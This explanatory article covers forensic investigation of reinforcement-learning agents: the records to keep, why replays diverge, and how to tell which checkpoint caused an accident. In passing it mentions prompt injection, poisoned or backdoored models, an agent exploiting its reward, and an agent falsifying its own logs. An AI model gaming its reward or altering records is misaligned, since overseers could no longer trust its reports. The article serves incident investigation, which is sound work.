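# Forensic analysis of reinforcement-learning agents: finding which learned behaviour caused a failure

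## Reinforcement learning and the forensic question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions without being shown the right ones, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play board games, control robots and, more recently, write code and operate software tools. When such an agent causes harm, somebody has to work out which part of its learned behaviour was responsible and how that behaviour came about. This work belongs to AI forensics, the investigation of AI systems after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that much of the literature instead uses the term for AI tools that assist ordinary digital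 investigations.

### How an agent learns

Engineers might train a robot in a simulated warehouse to carry boxes from shelves to a packing station. At each step, the robot's software, called the agent, receives a description of the situation, or state, including the robot's position, its load and nearby sensor readings. The agent picks an action, such as driving on, turning or stopping, and the simulated warehouse, which is its environment, moves to a new state. The reward function, the rule that scores behaviour during training, then returns a number, for example 10 when a box reaches the station and 0 otherwise. After a batch of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions with good results more likely, and the loop repeats. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

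The policy is the learned rule that connects situations to actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. If the robot turns into a short aisle at a certain junction eight times out of ten and otherwise goes the long way round, then π(short aisle | junction) is 0.8. A rollout is one run of a policy in an environment, and a trajectory is the ordered record of situations, actions and rewards from that run. Because the policy is probabilistic and the surroundings also vary, the same policy produces many different trajectories, and the log of an accident records one of them.

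Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ₊₁, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Let γ be 0.9. If the short aisle gets the box to the station on the fourth step after the junction, the return at the junction is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. If the long way takes eight steps, the return is 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.78. Training will push the robot into the short aisle because discounting makes early deliveries worth more, even though the reward function has no term for aisles.

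The value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its policy, v(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]. At the junction, this is 0.8 × 7.29 + 0.2 × 4.78, or about 6.79. A single action also has a value, which is 7.29 for turning into the short aisle. Many algorithms learn an estimate of these values alongside the policy, and the estimate is often still available for an investigator to use.

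Agents built on language models, such as those behind the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, fit the same scheme with larger units. For instance, *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an entire tool call as one action and the sequence of earlier observations and actions as the state, so the trajectory is the transcript. Most of the reward there comes from checking whether the agent completed the task, and the rest comes from scores for things like style or the use of particular tools.

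### Four questions about one accident

Suppose the robot is deployed in a real warehouse and hits a worker at a crossing in the short aisle. Investigators would need to answer four questions, and the answers might be as follows.

1. Which policy acted? The operator's records list the newest checkpoint for the whole fleet, but this robot had missed the update and was still running the previous one.
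2. Which decision mattered? The robot braked too late, though by then no braking could have prevented the collision. What mattered was its choice, two steps earlier, to enter the aisle at full speed.
3. What had the policy learned to do? It slowed down for obstacles that stood still and kept its speed towards anything that moved.
4. What in training taught it that? The simulated workers always stepped aside, so slowing down for them cost time and earned nothing.

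The investigation therefore identifies an update server, a moment in the run, a general habit and a flaw in a simulator. Different people may be responsible for each. Any one of these findings can also change without the others changing. If the simulated workers had behaved realistically but the reward function had not penalized hitting them, the robot might have learned the same habit, run the same checkpoint and made the same fatal choice at the same moment, but the reward code would need fixing rather than the simulator.

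However, a mistake about one answer can make the others wrong too. If the records list the newest checkpoint but the robot was running an older one, the investigators may test the wrong checkpoint, find that it slows down properly for pedestrians, and go looking for a broken sensor.

The cause of a failure may also lie outside the policy. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for coding agents, reports two examples from training. In one run, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, as it might if the policy had got worse, but only 60 of the 172 trajectories had reached verification, and the reasons the others stopped pointed to the task setup. In another run, all 1,024 trajectories ended after a single turn because the parser for the agent's tool calls was incompatible. Both diagnoses relied on large sets of trajectories, whereas investigators of an accident in the field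 may have only one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their argument around a hypothetical case with even more possible causes. An AI assistant at a financial advisory firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be a poisoned fine-tuning set, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, a prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads), a model update, or weak authorisation checks on the assistant's tools. Of the four questions, the update bears on which policy acted, and the poisoned data bears on what training taught. With a corrupted document or an injected prompt, the policy may have behaved much as usual, but on bad input. The weak checks are outside the policy and could well have contributed alongside any of the other causes.

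### Why the fault cannot be looked up

Failures are easier to trace in ordinary software. A programmer investigating a conventional warehouse controller can open the source code, find the line that compares the distance to an obstacle with a threshold, and see that the threshold is wrong. That line explains the failure, and the version history usually shows who wrote it. In a table in *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) contrast classical software, which encodes knowledge in code and rules that come from domain experts, with AI systems, which encode it in parameters that come from training data.

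They do see one advantage for the investigator, which is that AI systems have simple control flow, and in reinforcement learning the policy is often just a very large lookup table of situations and actions. With such a table, an investigator could look up the row for "loaded, at the crossing, person ahead" and read off the action. That works for small problems, but a robot with cameras hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so engineers replace the table with a neural network. Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* that this helps the agent generalise across a huge number of situations but makes its decisions less transparent.

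Two properties of these agents prevent investigators from tracing a failure to a line of code, as a programmer might. The first is policy opacity. Nobody can read the weights of a neural policy as rules or reasons, and the weights that produced the failure also shape the agent's response to many other situations. Standard training plots help little because, according to *Ghost Policies* (2025), they track abstract metrics and give little idea of what the agent does. The second property is self-learning. The agent learns from experience it generates itself, so what it learned depends on what its earlier versions happened to try. Any change to the policy changes the distribution of trajectories, which is why *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) stresses keeping track of which policy collected which data. Where learning continues after deployment, everyday operation also trains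 the agent, and the network that investigators seize may differ from the one that acted.

Retraining from scratch does not reliably reproduce the old policy either. Schneider and Breitinger list random initialisation, the random order of training data and non-deterministic hardware among the obstacles to getting an identical model. They also say that a culprit could reset the system after the event, and leave open how to detect this.

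Investigators have to infer the cause of a failure from records, behaviour and experiments. The standard of proof is also higher than in debugging, where an engineer can stop once the system works again. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a forensic finding must hold up when outsiders challenge it in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. That requires intact evidence, reproducible results and a documented chain of custody. The same standard separates forensics from interpretability research, which usually tries to explain how a model behaves in general and does not need to reconstruct a specific incident.

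### The origin of the field

Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave the first working definition of AI forensics in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*. They describe the field as the "scientific and legal tools, techniques, and protocols" for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They argued that AI safety research concentrated on preventing failures, but companies were deploying AI much faster than that research advanced, so failures would happen and somebody would have to investigate them. In the slides for their talk, they call this "the need for autopsy" and give it a technical purpose, to debug and prevent failures, and a legal one, to settle liability, negligence or criminal intent.

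Their paper sets out five questions: what sequence of events and conditions led to the failure, whether malice played a part, who is responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it took place. The slides explain "where" as the stage or component at fault. These questions are broader than the four about the robot and depend on their answers. For example, it is hard to say who was responsible for the collision before knowing whether it began with a missed update or with a simulator. The answers also had to hold up legally, so the paper links the field to the Daubert criteria, which US courts use to judge scientific evidence.

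Baggili and Behzadan then divide the field into four branches by what the investigator examines.

| Branch | What it examines | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Training forensics | The training process, the dataset and the training environment | The reward code, the simulator and the history of changes to both |
| Substrate forensics | The hardware and software that host the system, including sensors and actuators | A faulty distance sensor, a worn brake, a corrupted memory cell |
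| Application forensics | The product around the model, through its usage, authentication and file logs | The dispatch software that sent the robot down that aisle |
| Model forensics | The deployed model: its authenticity, its makers, its internal values, any hidden backdoor | The checkpoint on the robot and its response to a person ahead |

Baggili and Behzadan discuss reinforcement learning directly in only a few sentences. Within training forensics, they name the misspecified objective as a major cause of AI failures. The designers reward something slightly different from what they want, and the agent learns what they reward. The paper also treats exploration, the way an agent tries unfamiliar actions during training, as evidence. A poor choice of exploration technique can leave the agent with behaviour that breaks down when conditions change. For example, a robot that hardly ever tried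 slowing down near people would have had little chance to learn what slowing down achieves.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, they write, the environment is the analogue of the training data. An unrepresentative or manipulated environment can cause failures just as a bad dataset can, so investigators should ask for the environment and its modification history. The comparison is useful but limited, because a simulator, unlike a fixed dataset, responds to the agent, and two policies in the same simulator can collect very different experience. Investigators therefore also need the recorded rollouts to establish what the robot encountered in training. Later work has kept the analogy. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, places environment forensics under data acquisition and preparation rather than model development, which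 suits a dataset better than a simulator that runs throughout training.

The remaining suggestion, which falls under model forensics, is to record the agent's value estimates, since they may help to show where a failure came from. Tapley and colleagues later used such estimates in a similar way, though to check agents before deployment. They took a publicly available agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft and grouped the situations it encountered. In one group of final situations, both the expected return and the reward were low, and the images showed the craft crashing hard into the ground. They call this an expected failure. In another group, the expected return was high but the reward was low, which they call an unexpected failure. This distinction can help an investigator, because a high estimate just before a disaster suggests that the agent had badly misjudged its situation. But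 the estimate predicts reward, which need not track harm. If the reward function did not penalise hitting people, the robot's estimate could stay high throughout the collision.

Baggili and Behzadan outlined the field without running experiments, and Schneider and Breitinger, whose case study used an image classifier, left reinforcement-learning systems to future work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still find Baggili and Behzadan's outline useful, but note that it predates today's large general-purpose models and barely covers retrieval stores or agents' action traces. Staeves and colleagues object to its definition of the field because it covers only failures and so excludes crimes committed with AI that worked properly. "Failure" is also an awkward term in reinforcement learning, because an agent that hurts someone while collecting exactly the reward its designers specified has failed to do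 what they intended, even though it succeeded by the reward function.

*FALC* also gives a rough idea of how hard the four questions are. Staeves and colleagues judge that established techniques are enough to find out whether someone replaced a model during deployment and to reconstruct what an AI system did, but that new techniques are needed to determine what a model is capable of and how its training settings affected it. This suggests that the identity of the policy is the easiest to establish, and the learned behaviour and its source in training are the hardest. The decision that mattered falls in between, because a complete list of actions does not show which one it was. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they tried out their scheme on only one real investigation, of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car. They also warn that investigators can rarely tell from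 a model's behaviour alone whether someone put a property there on purpose or it emerged in training, which bears on the question of malice.

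## The records an investigation needs

Each answer in the warehouse case depended on a record kept before the accident. The robot had to store which checkpoint it was running, the incident log had to include the robot's speed as it entered the aisle, and the developers had to keep the simulator in which workers always stepped aside. Investigators can seldom replace a missing record by running the agent again, because a second run of the same policy often turns out differently.

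### One line for every run

Developers usually follow training through a few scores, above all the reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues for saving the whole trajectory as well. The book draws on Verma's attempts to train language-model agents on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs), including an agent that answers questions using a search tool. Two versions of such an agent can have the same accuracy even if one answers from search results and the other ignores the tool and answers from memory. Accuracy alone does not show that the second will fail on questions about things it has not memorised.

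A score also gives poor warning of a problem once the agent has found an unintended way to earn it, because the score then goes up. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of one of Verma's runs, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exact answers to held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The held-out test revealed a problem, but only the trajectories could show what the agent was doing instead. Saved trajectories also let developers check old runs for newly discovered problems without repeating the training.

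Verma therefore writes one line to a log file for every run, with these fields:

| Field | Why Verma keeps it |
|---|---|
| Run, step, sample and dataset identifiers | To link the line to a checkpoint and an evaluation |
| Hash of the prompt | To spot duplicates without storing the prompt each time |
| Full text of the completion | To parse it again when the reward code changes |
| Tool calls | To detect excessive, invalid or missing calls |
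| Digest of the tool responses | To check answers against what the tools returned, without huge logs |
| Total reward | The single number that training uses |
| Reward by component | To find out which term the agent exploited |
| Correctness scores | To know whether the answer was right |
| Grounding, number of queries, redundancy | To audit behaviour |
| Flags for format errors, parsing errors and cut-off text | To catch failures that nobody would otherwise notice |
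| Versions of the reward code and parser | To reproduce scores from older code |

This schema is meant for debugging, and some of its data-saving measures would hinder an accident investigation. Investigators can use a prompt's hash, a short fingerprint of its text, to confirm a candidate prompt but not to recover a lost one. Verma also suggests logging only a sample of the training runs if the volume gets too high, which is enough to follow a trend but may well leave out the rare run that matters. The table also has no field for action probabilities. Seeds and software versions go into a separate file, the run manifest, which Verma attaches to every checkpoint.

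### What each record settles

Without the observations, investigators cannot tell a bad decision from a reasonable decision on bad input. If the robot's sensors missed the worker, keeping its speed was a reasonable response to input that showed an empty aisle. Security footage cannot settle this, because it shows the worker but not the sensor readings. The log has to contain the input as the policy received it. For a language agent, that means the complete prompt after the software has assembled it. Verma's manifest includes a hash of the prompt template, since training and evaluation sometimes format the same conversation differently.

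Tool responses are also observations. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial assistant case, a corrupted document or an injected instruction would have reached the model through a tool response, and a digest might not preserve the planted text. Repeating the tool call later may not return the same response, because the web page or database may have changed.

Investigators need the probability of each action as well as the action itself, because the probability shows how typical the action was. If the turn into the short aisle had a probability of 0.8, the robot did what it usually does at that junction. If the probability was 0.001, the policy would have acted differently 999 times out of 1,000, and investigators should ask why it could take that action at all. They can recompute a missing probability only if they have both the checkpoint and the observation.

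The checkpoint identifier records which policy acted. Without it, investigators may test the wrong one. A hash of the weights is safer than a file name, which somebody may reuse. But the same weights can behave differently under different serving software. Verma compared a model's normal output with its output when the software stored intermediate results in a compressed 8-bit format. The most likely next token differed at about 40% of positions. The average divergence between the probabilities was 7.61 nats per token, compared with Verma's limit of 0.05. Investigators therefore also need a record of the serving engine, its version and its number formats.

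Investigators need the reward broken down by component to help determine what training taught. A total of 7 might be 10 for a delivery minus 3 for a near miss, or 7 for a slow delivery without incident, and only the components distinguish the two. They also need the version of the reward code, because the same trajectory can earn a different reward after an update. The parser version matters because the reward can depend on what the parser extracts. Verma's training library passed the reward function only the agent's text and the correct answer, so a parser had to extract the tool calls and search results from the transcript. A fault in such a parser can give correct behaviour a low reward. It also corrupts the log field that lists the tool calls, so investigators need the full text to check which calls the agent made.

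Investigators need the environment version to find flaws like the one in the warehouse simulator. If the developers have since made the simulated workers more realistic and kept no old copy, nobody can show what the robot learned from. A version number alone may not be enough. One of Verma's quantisation tools stopped working with current software after its maintainers archived the project. In another case, a component sped up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead. The share of its guesses that were accepted fell from about 28% in an early test to 0.05% in a later one, which used the same model and a newer engine. Verma cannot say whether the engine caused the drop, because the original launch settings were lost. A working copy of the whole software environment, with the launch command, would avoid both problems.

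Finally, random seeds are supposed to let investigators repeat a run exactly. Without the seeds, investigators can still run the policy many times and count how often the failure occurs.

### Types of evidence and access

Schneider and Breitinger sort the evidence about an AI system into four types and ask how much of each an investigator can get. Training data is everything that contributed to the model's weights. Testing and observational data consists of inputs the model responded to without learning from them, and often includes the record of the incident. The third type is the system itself. Investigators may have the suspect system, only a similar one, such as another drone of the same type, or neither. The fourth type is the system's internals. Investigators have white-box access if the source code is available, grey-box access if they have a compiled model and can observe how it uses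 memory, and black-box access if they can only try inputs and look at the outputs.

The scheme needs some adjustment for reinforcement learning. White-box access to a neural policy has to include the weights, since the code describes the network's structure but little of its behaviour. A similar system is a weak substitute if behaviour depends on the checkpoint, as it did with the robot that had missed an update. Training and observational data can also overlap. In their earlier preprint, Schneider and Breitinger count operating data as training data if the system keeps learning, so an accident log may contain experience that later changed the policy. They add that observational data is more useful than training data for reconstructing a missing model, because it contains decisions the model made. Training rollouts have some of the same advantage, since they record the decisions of earlier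 checkpoints.

Access to the agent also determines which missing records investigators can recreate. If they have the weights and the observation, they can calculate an action's probability in one forward pass. With only black-box access, they have to estimate it from repeated trials, and an action with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 trials.

### Why a seed may not bring back the run

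A seed is the starting number of a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed always produces the same series of numbers. A policy that enters the short aisle with probability 0.8 will therefore enter it on the same occasions when rerun with the same seed, provided the program requests its random numbers in the same order. Training often changes that order because developers tend to run many copies of an environment in parallel. If the copies share a generator, whichever finishes first takes the next number, so a slight delay on one processor can change which robot turns into the aisle.

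A log entry with one seed may cover only part of the randomness in training. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five common sources: GPU operations, the environment, the policy, the initial weights and which experiences are used for each update. They switched the GPU to deterministic operations and gave each of the other sources its own seed. Separate training runs on the video game Breakout then produced identical weights, but the same program gave a different learning curve on a second machine. They note that small early differences build up because the agent learns from its own experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passes the same seed to Python and two of its libraries, and warns that the deterministic setting may still not cover every operation.

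Retraining with a different seed can produce quite a different agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed so much that the groups looked like samples from different distributions (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). If investigators retrain the warehouse robot once and the new version slows down for people, that does not rule out the simulator as the cause of the failure.

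A language model's output can vary even when the model makes no random choices. At temperature zero, or greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token. But computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

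Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have". The texts may then diverge substantially, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains with a similar example. An agent that writes a different word can end up making a different tool call and getting a different result.

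The order of addition often changes because of other people's requests. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU divides up long sums (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Horace He and others at Thinking Machines had identified this as the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), where they explain that batch size varies unpredictably with server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). An agent's exact output can therefore depend on how busy the server was, but the agent's own log does not normally include the server's load.

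### How often language models diverge

Horace He and colleagues ran the same prompt repeatedly at temperature zero and got 80 different completions from standard software. After they replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, every completion was identical.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens. In the 32-bit format FP32, both figures were zero. The accuracy result is less serious than it looks, because the set has only 30 problems, and on a larger set the deviation was about one point. The variation in length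 is harder to dismiss. A comparable model that does not write long reasoning varied by only 211 tokens on the same problems, which suggests that agents with a long chain of thought are especially hard to replay.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, compared a small model's next-token choices at batch sizes of 1 and 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19%) changed with the batch size, and all 62 were near-ties. None changed when the run at batch size 1 was repeated. If such changes were independent, about half of all 365-token outputs would contain at least one. In a separate test on maths problems in BF16, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

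Investigators who test a system at only one sequence length could wrongly conclude that it is deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical differences at any batch size they tried with sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered more than half of the steps.

The same work also found that the computation repeats exactly for a given batch size and sequence length, and that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics. The variation therefore comes from a small number of possible calculations. Investigators with the same hardware and software could replay a transcript under each plausible batch size and see whether any replay matches. Operators could also prevent the problem, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that batch-independent operations cause about a twofold slowdown, and FP32 needs roughly twice the memory and computation.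 Few operators are likely to accept that for every request just in case of an accident.

A failed replay does not show that the log is wrong. The original record remains the best evidence of what happened, provided that no one, including the agent, has falsified it. Replays are more useful when many are run to estimate how often the policy produces the recorded behaviour.

### A log with only actions

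Suppose the robot's log has a time and an action for each step, but no observations and no checkpoint identifier. It shows that the robot turned into the short aisle at full speed at step 41, kept its speed at step 42 and braked at step 43.

Investigators can draw some conclusions from only this log, a map and the place of the collision. If the robot's full speed is 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2² / (2 × 1), or 2 metres, to stop from full speed. If it began braking 1.2 metres from the worker, it could no longer avoid the collision. At half speed it would have needed only 0.5 metres. Investigators can establish that the robot braked too late for its speed without knowing which policy was in control.

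It is much harder to tell which policy that was. Suppose there are two candidate checkpoints. In tests with a person ahead, the older one keeps its speed with probability 0.95 and the newer one with probability 0.05. In an empty aisle, both keep it with probability 0.99. Schneider and Breitinger suggest asking how likely each suspect model is to make the recorded decisions. If the log showed that the sensors had detected the worker at step 42, keeping speed would be 19 times as likely under the older checkpoint (0.95 / 0.05). If the log didn't include the observation, investigators would have to allow for a sensor fault that made the aisle look empty. If they gave a fault a probability of 0.5, the probability of keeping speed would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.97 for the older checkpoint and 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.52 for the newer one. The ratio would drop from 19 to about 1.9.

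Two explanations now fit the log almost equally well. Either the older checkpoint ran with working sensors, which gives the recorded action a probability of 0.95, or the newer one ran with faulty sensors, which gives it 0.99. Investigators would look at the update server and the simulator in the first case, and at whoever maintains the sensors in the second. They could have told the two cases apart if the action probabilities had been logged, because only the older checkpoint with a person in view gives 0.95.

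The update server's records wrongly list the newest checkpoint for the whole fleet, so they cannot establish which one the robot was running. Investigators can still test how each checkpoint behaves around people and look for the cause in its training. But they cannot say which checkpoint's behaviour explains the collision unless the robot's storage still holds the weights it was running that day, and the next update may overwrite them.

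## Establishing which policy acted

The checkpoint the warehouse robot was running matters only if the robot carried out the policy's commands. If its brake was worn, it might have hit the worker under either checkpoint. Investigators should therefore test the machinery first, then compare the logged actions with those each candidate policy was likely to produce.

### Ruling out causes outside the policy

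Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) formalize this test in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*. They start with the policy, a simulator of its environment and the observations from a run. A consistency function scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the observations came from an agent following that policy in a world that behaves like the simulator. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, investigators look for failed actions, meaning those that led to a state that would be very unlikely if everything worked.

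For example, the robot's brakes should slow it from 2 metres per second to 1 within a second. If the log shows a braking command and then a speed of 1.8, the brakes are suspect. The check is this simple only when the simulator predicts a single next state. If some floors are slippery, investigators must weigh several possible outcomes for each command. Natan and colleagues expect intermittent faults, such as a part that fails when it overheats, to be harder to diagnose because the fault may or may not occur at any given step. Gaps in the observations can leave several diagnoses possible.

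The result also depends on what investigators know about faults. If they know only how working brakes behave, they can conclude that the brakes were abnormal, which is enough to justify replacing them. If they also know how worn brakes behave, they can show how the wear led to the collision. Natan and colleagues suggest that this fuller explanation is useful for updating policies and calculating compensation.

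Their paper defines the problem and provides test data, but reports no results from a diagnosis method. The data come from seven standard environments, including pole balancing and Pong, in which the researchers replaced some of the policy's actions with others. Sensor faults need a different check because they change what the policy receives. Investigators could compare the logged readings with an independent record, such as security footage. For a language agent, they would check the tools and the parser, which was at fault in one of the *LEGO-RL* runs.

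The consistency function takes the policy as given, so if investigators enter the wrong checkpoint, the result may be low even though the brakes worked correctly. They can avoid this by checking only whether each logged command had its expected effect, because that effect does not depend on which policy issued the command.

Sometimes the crash destroys the evidence for such checks. Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* describes FIRA, a tool the university's researchers developed for drone crashes that destroy the onboard computer. FIRA tests whether a poisoned machine-learning model caused the crash, which is a narrower question than which policy was flying.

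### Comparing the candidates

If the machinery worked, the simplest way to identify the policy is to compare the hash of the weights on the robot with the hashes of known checkpoints. Ordinary system logs can help too. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital model that suddenly starts giving bad advice about surgery. Somebody may have replaced the model, and a download command in the logs might reveal it. If the weights are missing or someone may have changed them since the accident, investigators can use the logged actions as evidence.

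The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of terms. The policy determines the probability of each action, and the environment determines the probability of each new state:

P(trajectory | π) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here s stands for the complete input that the policy received. To compare two candidates, π₁ and π₂, investigators divide one probability by the other. The environment terms are the same for both, because a floor is equally slippery whichever checkpoint is driving, so they cancel:

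P(trajectory | π₂) / P(trajectory | π₁) = Π π₂(aₜ|sₜ) / π₁(aₜ|sₜ)

Investigators therefore don't need a model of the warehouse. They only need to give each candidate the logged inputs and read off the probability of the logged action. Suppose a log contains four actions:

| Action | Probability under checkpoint 1 | Probability under checkpoint 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
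| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.00 |
| All four | 0.0504 | 0.2268 | 4.5 |

The log is 4.5 times as likely under checkpoint 2, even though checkpoint 1 fits the second and third actions slightly better. Nearly all the evidence comes from the fourth action.

To turn the ratio into a probability, investigators multiply it by the odds they would have given checkpoint 2 before seeing the log, then convert the resulting odds. If they start from even odds, the result is 4.5 to 1, and the probability of checkpoint 2 is 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%. If reliable records show that nine out of ten robots in the fleet were running checkpoint 1, the odds for checkpoint 2 start at 1 to 9 and end at 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%.

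For a language agent, the probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between models compound. If one model gives each token a probability that is on average 1% higher than another model's, the ratio of their probabilities for a 1,000-token action is about 21,000 to 1. Small errors compound in the same way, so investigators have to compute the probabilities with the original serving software, number format and sampling settings.

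At temperature zero, rounding can reverse a near-tie between tokens, so ruling out a candidate model over one mismatch could eliminate the model that generated the text. In theory one mismatch would be enough, because every token except the most probable one has a probability of zero. It is safer to use the probabilities computed before a token is selected to check whether all the mismatches are near-ties.

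Schneider and Breitinger proposed comparing suspects by their decisions. According to the abstract of the first version of their preprint, *AI Forensics* (2020), they tested their methods in two case studies, one with reinforcement learning and one with convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition. They concluded that identifying the responsible system is often difficult and requires extensive expertise in machine learning. The later published version keeps only the image classifier, so its worked example involves single decisions rather than trajectories.

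### How the comparison can mislead

The 82% is valid only if one of the two checkpoints produced the log. If there was a third, unlisted checkpoint that gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.9, the log has a probability of 0.6561 under that checkpoint, almost three times as high as under checkpoint 2. If all three checkpoints are equally likely at the start, the probability that checkpoint 2 produced the log falls from 82% to 24%.

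Comparing candidate policies cannot reveal that all of them are wrong. Investigators can get some warning of this by running the favoured candidate many times in similar situations and recording how probable its own actions usually are. If the actions in the accident log are far less probable under that candidate, either the policy that acted is missing from the list or something else went wrong, such as a corrupted log.

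If the log does not show what the robot saw at some step, investigators have to average each candidate's probability over everything the robot might have seen, weighted by how likely each observation was. These weights depend on the environment, so the environment terms no longer cancel. In the warehouse, an even chance of a sensor fault cut the ratio from 19 to about 1.9. The terms also fail to cancel if an update changed more than the policy. For example, the newer checkpoint may have come with new sensor software that would have given the robot different inputs.

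Candidates that differ only in rare situations are hard to tell apart even with a complete log. In an empty aisle, the older and newer warehouse checkpoints both keep their speed with probability 0.99, so 1,000 steps through empty aisles leave the likelihood ratio at 1. Only steps with a person ahead can distinguish them, and the accident log may contain just one, at the moment of the collision. Investigators would then be identifying the checkpoint from the same action they want to explain. Earlier logs from the same robot can solve this problem, provided it was running the same checkpoint all day. If it had kept its speed towards a person on three occasions earlier that day, those steps alone would give a ratio of 19³, or 6,859 to 1.

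### When the policy has been overwritten

Some systems keep learning after deployment. Suppose the warehouse robot updates its weights every night from that day's experience, using a reward function that penalises collisions. It hits a worker on Monday afternoon, and during that night's update it learns from the collision and becomes more careful. When investigators collect and test it on Tuesday, it slows down for people. No test of this robot can show how it behaved on Monday, because the new weights have replaced the old ones.

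If the agent's weights are updated during a run, several policies may have acted in it. The likelihood formula still works, but investigators have to apply it with the weights the agent was using at each step, and they are unlikely to have a copy of every version.

Investigators may be able to rebuild the lost policy by repeating its updates if they have an older copy, the experience recorded since then and the update code. The sources of randomness that affect retraining can also make the rebuilt policy differ from the original, so they need a way to check it. Logged action probabilities are especially useful for this. Many policies might choose the same action at a given step, such as keeping speed, but if the log records probabilities of 0.95, 0.71 and 0.88 for the actions taken at three steps and the rebuilt policy gives the same values, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

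If investigators lack the records to rebuild the policy that acted, they can test the last copy saved before the accident and the first saved after it. If neither copy slows down when approaching people, the policy in between probably didn't either. If the copies differ, investigators cannot tell from the tests whether the accident happened before or after the behaviour changed. A saved history of checkpoints shortens the interval between the two copies.

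Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility for AI systems. In digital forensics, such an order sets priorities for collecting evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. For an agent that is still learning, this would mean stopping the updates and copying the weights before doing anything else. Otherwise, even a test drive could become training data and change the evidence.

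An attacker can also exploit continual learning. Edwards and colleagues list gradual poisoning among the threats to a deployed model. If each malicious input shifts the policy only slightly, no single update may look suspicious. Investigators would then have to compare copies of the policy saved far apart in time, if the operator kept any.

### Systems with more than one policy

A product may contain several policies. One might choose the robot's route while another controls its speed. Entering the aisle and braking late would then result from different policies, possibly made by different suppliers. Investigators need to identify which policy produced each important action, and they cannot do that from a single version number for the robot.

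Some services use a router, a component that sends each request to one of several models. If the log does not record which model the router chose, investigators can estimate each model's probability by multiplying the probability that the router picks it by the probability that it takes the logged action, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the models. Suppose the router sends 90% of requests to a small model, which makes a certain harmful tool call 1% of the time, and the rest to a large model, which makes it 20% of the time. The products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability that the large model made the call is 0.02 / 0.029, or 69%.

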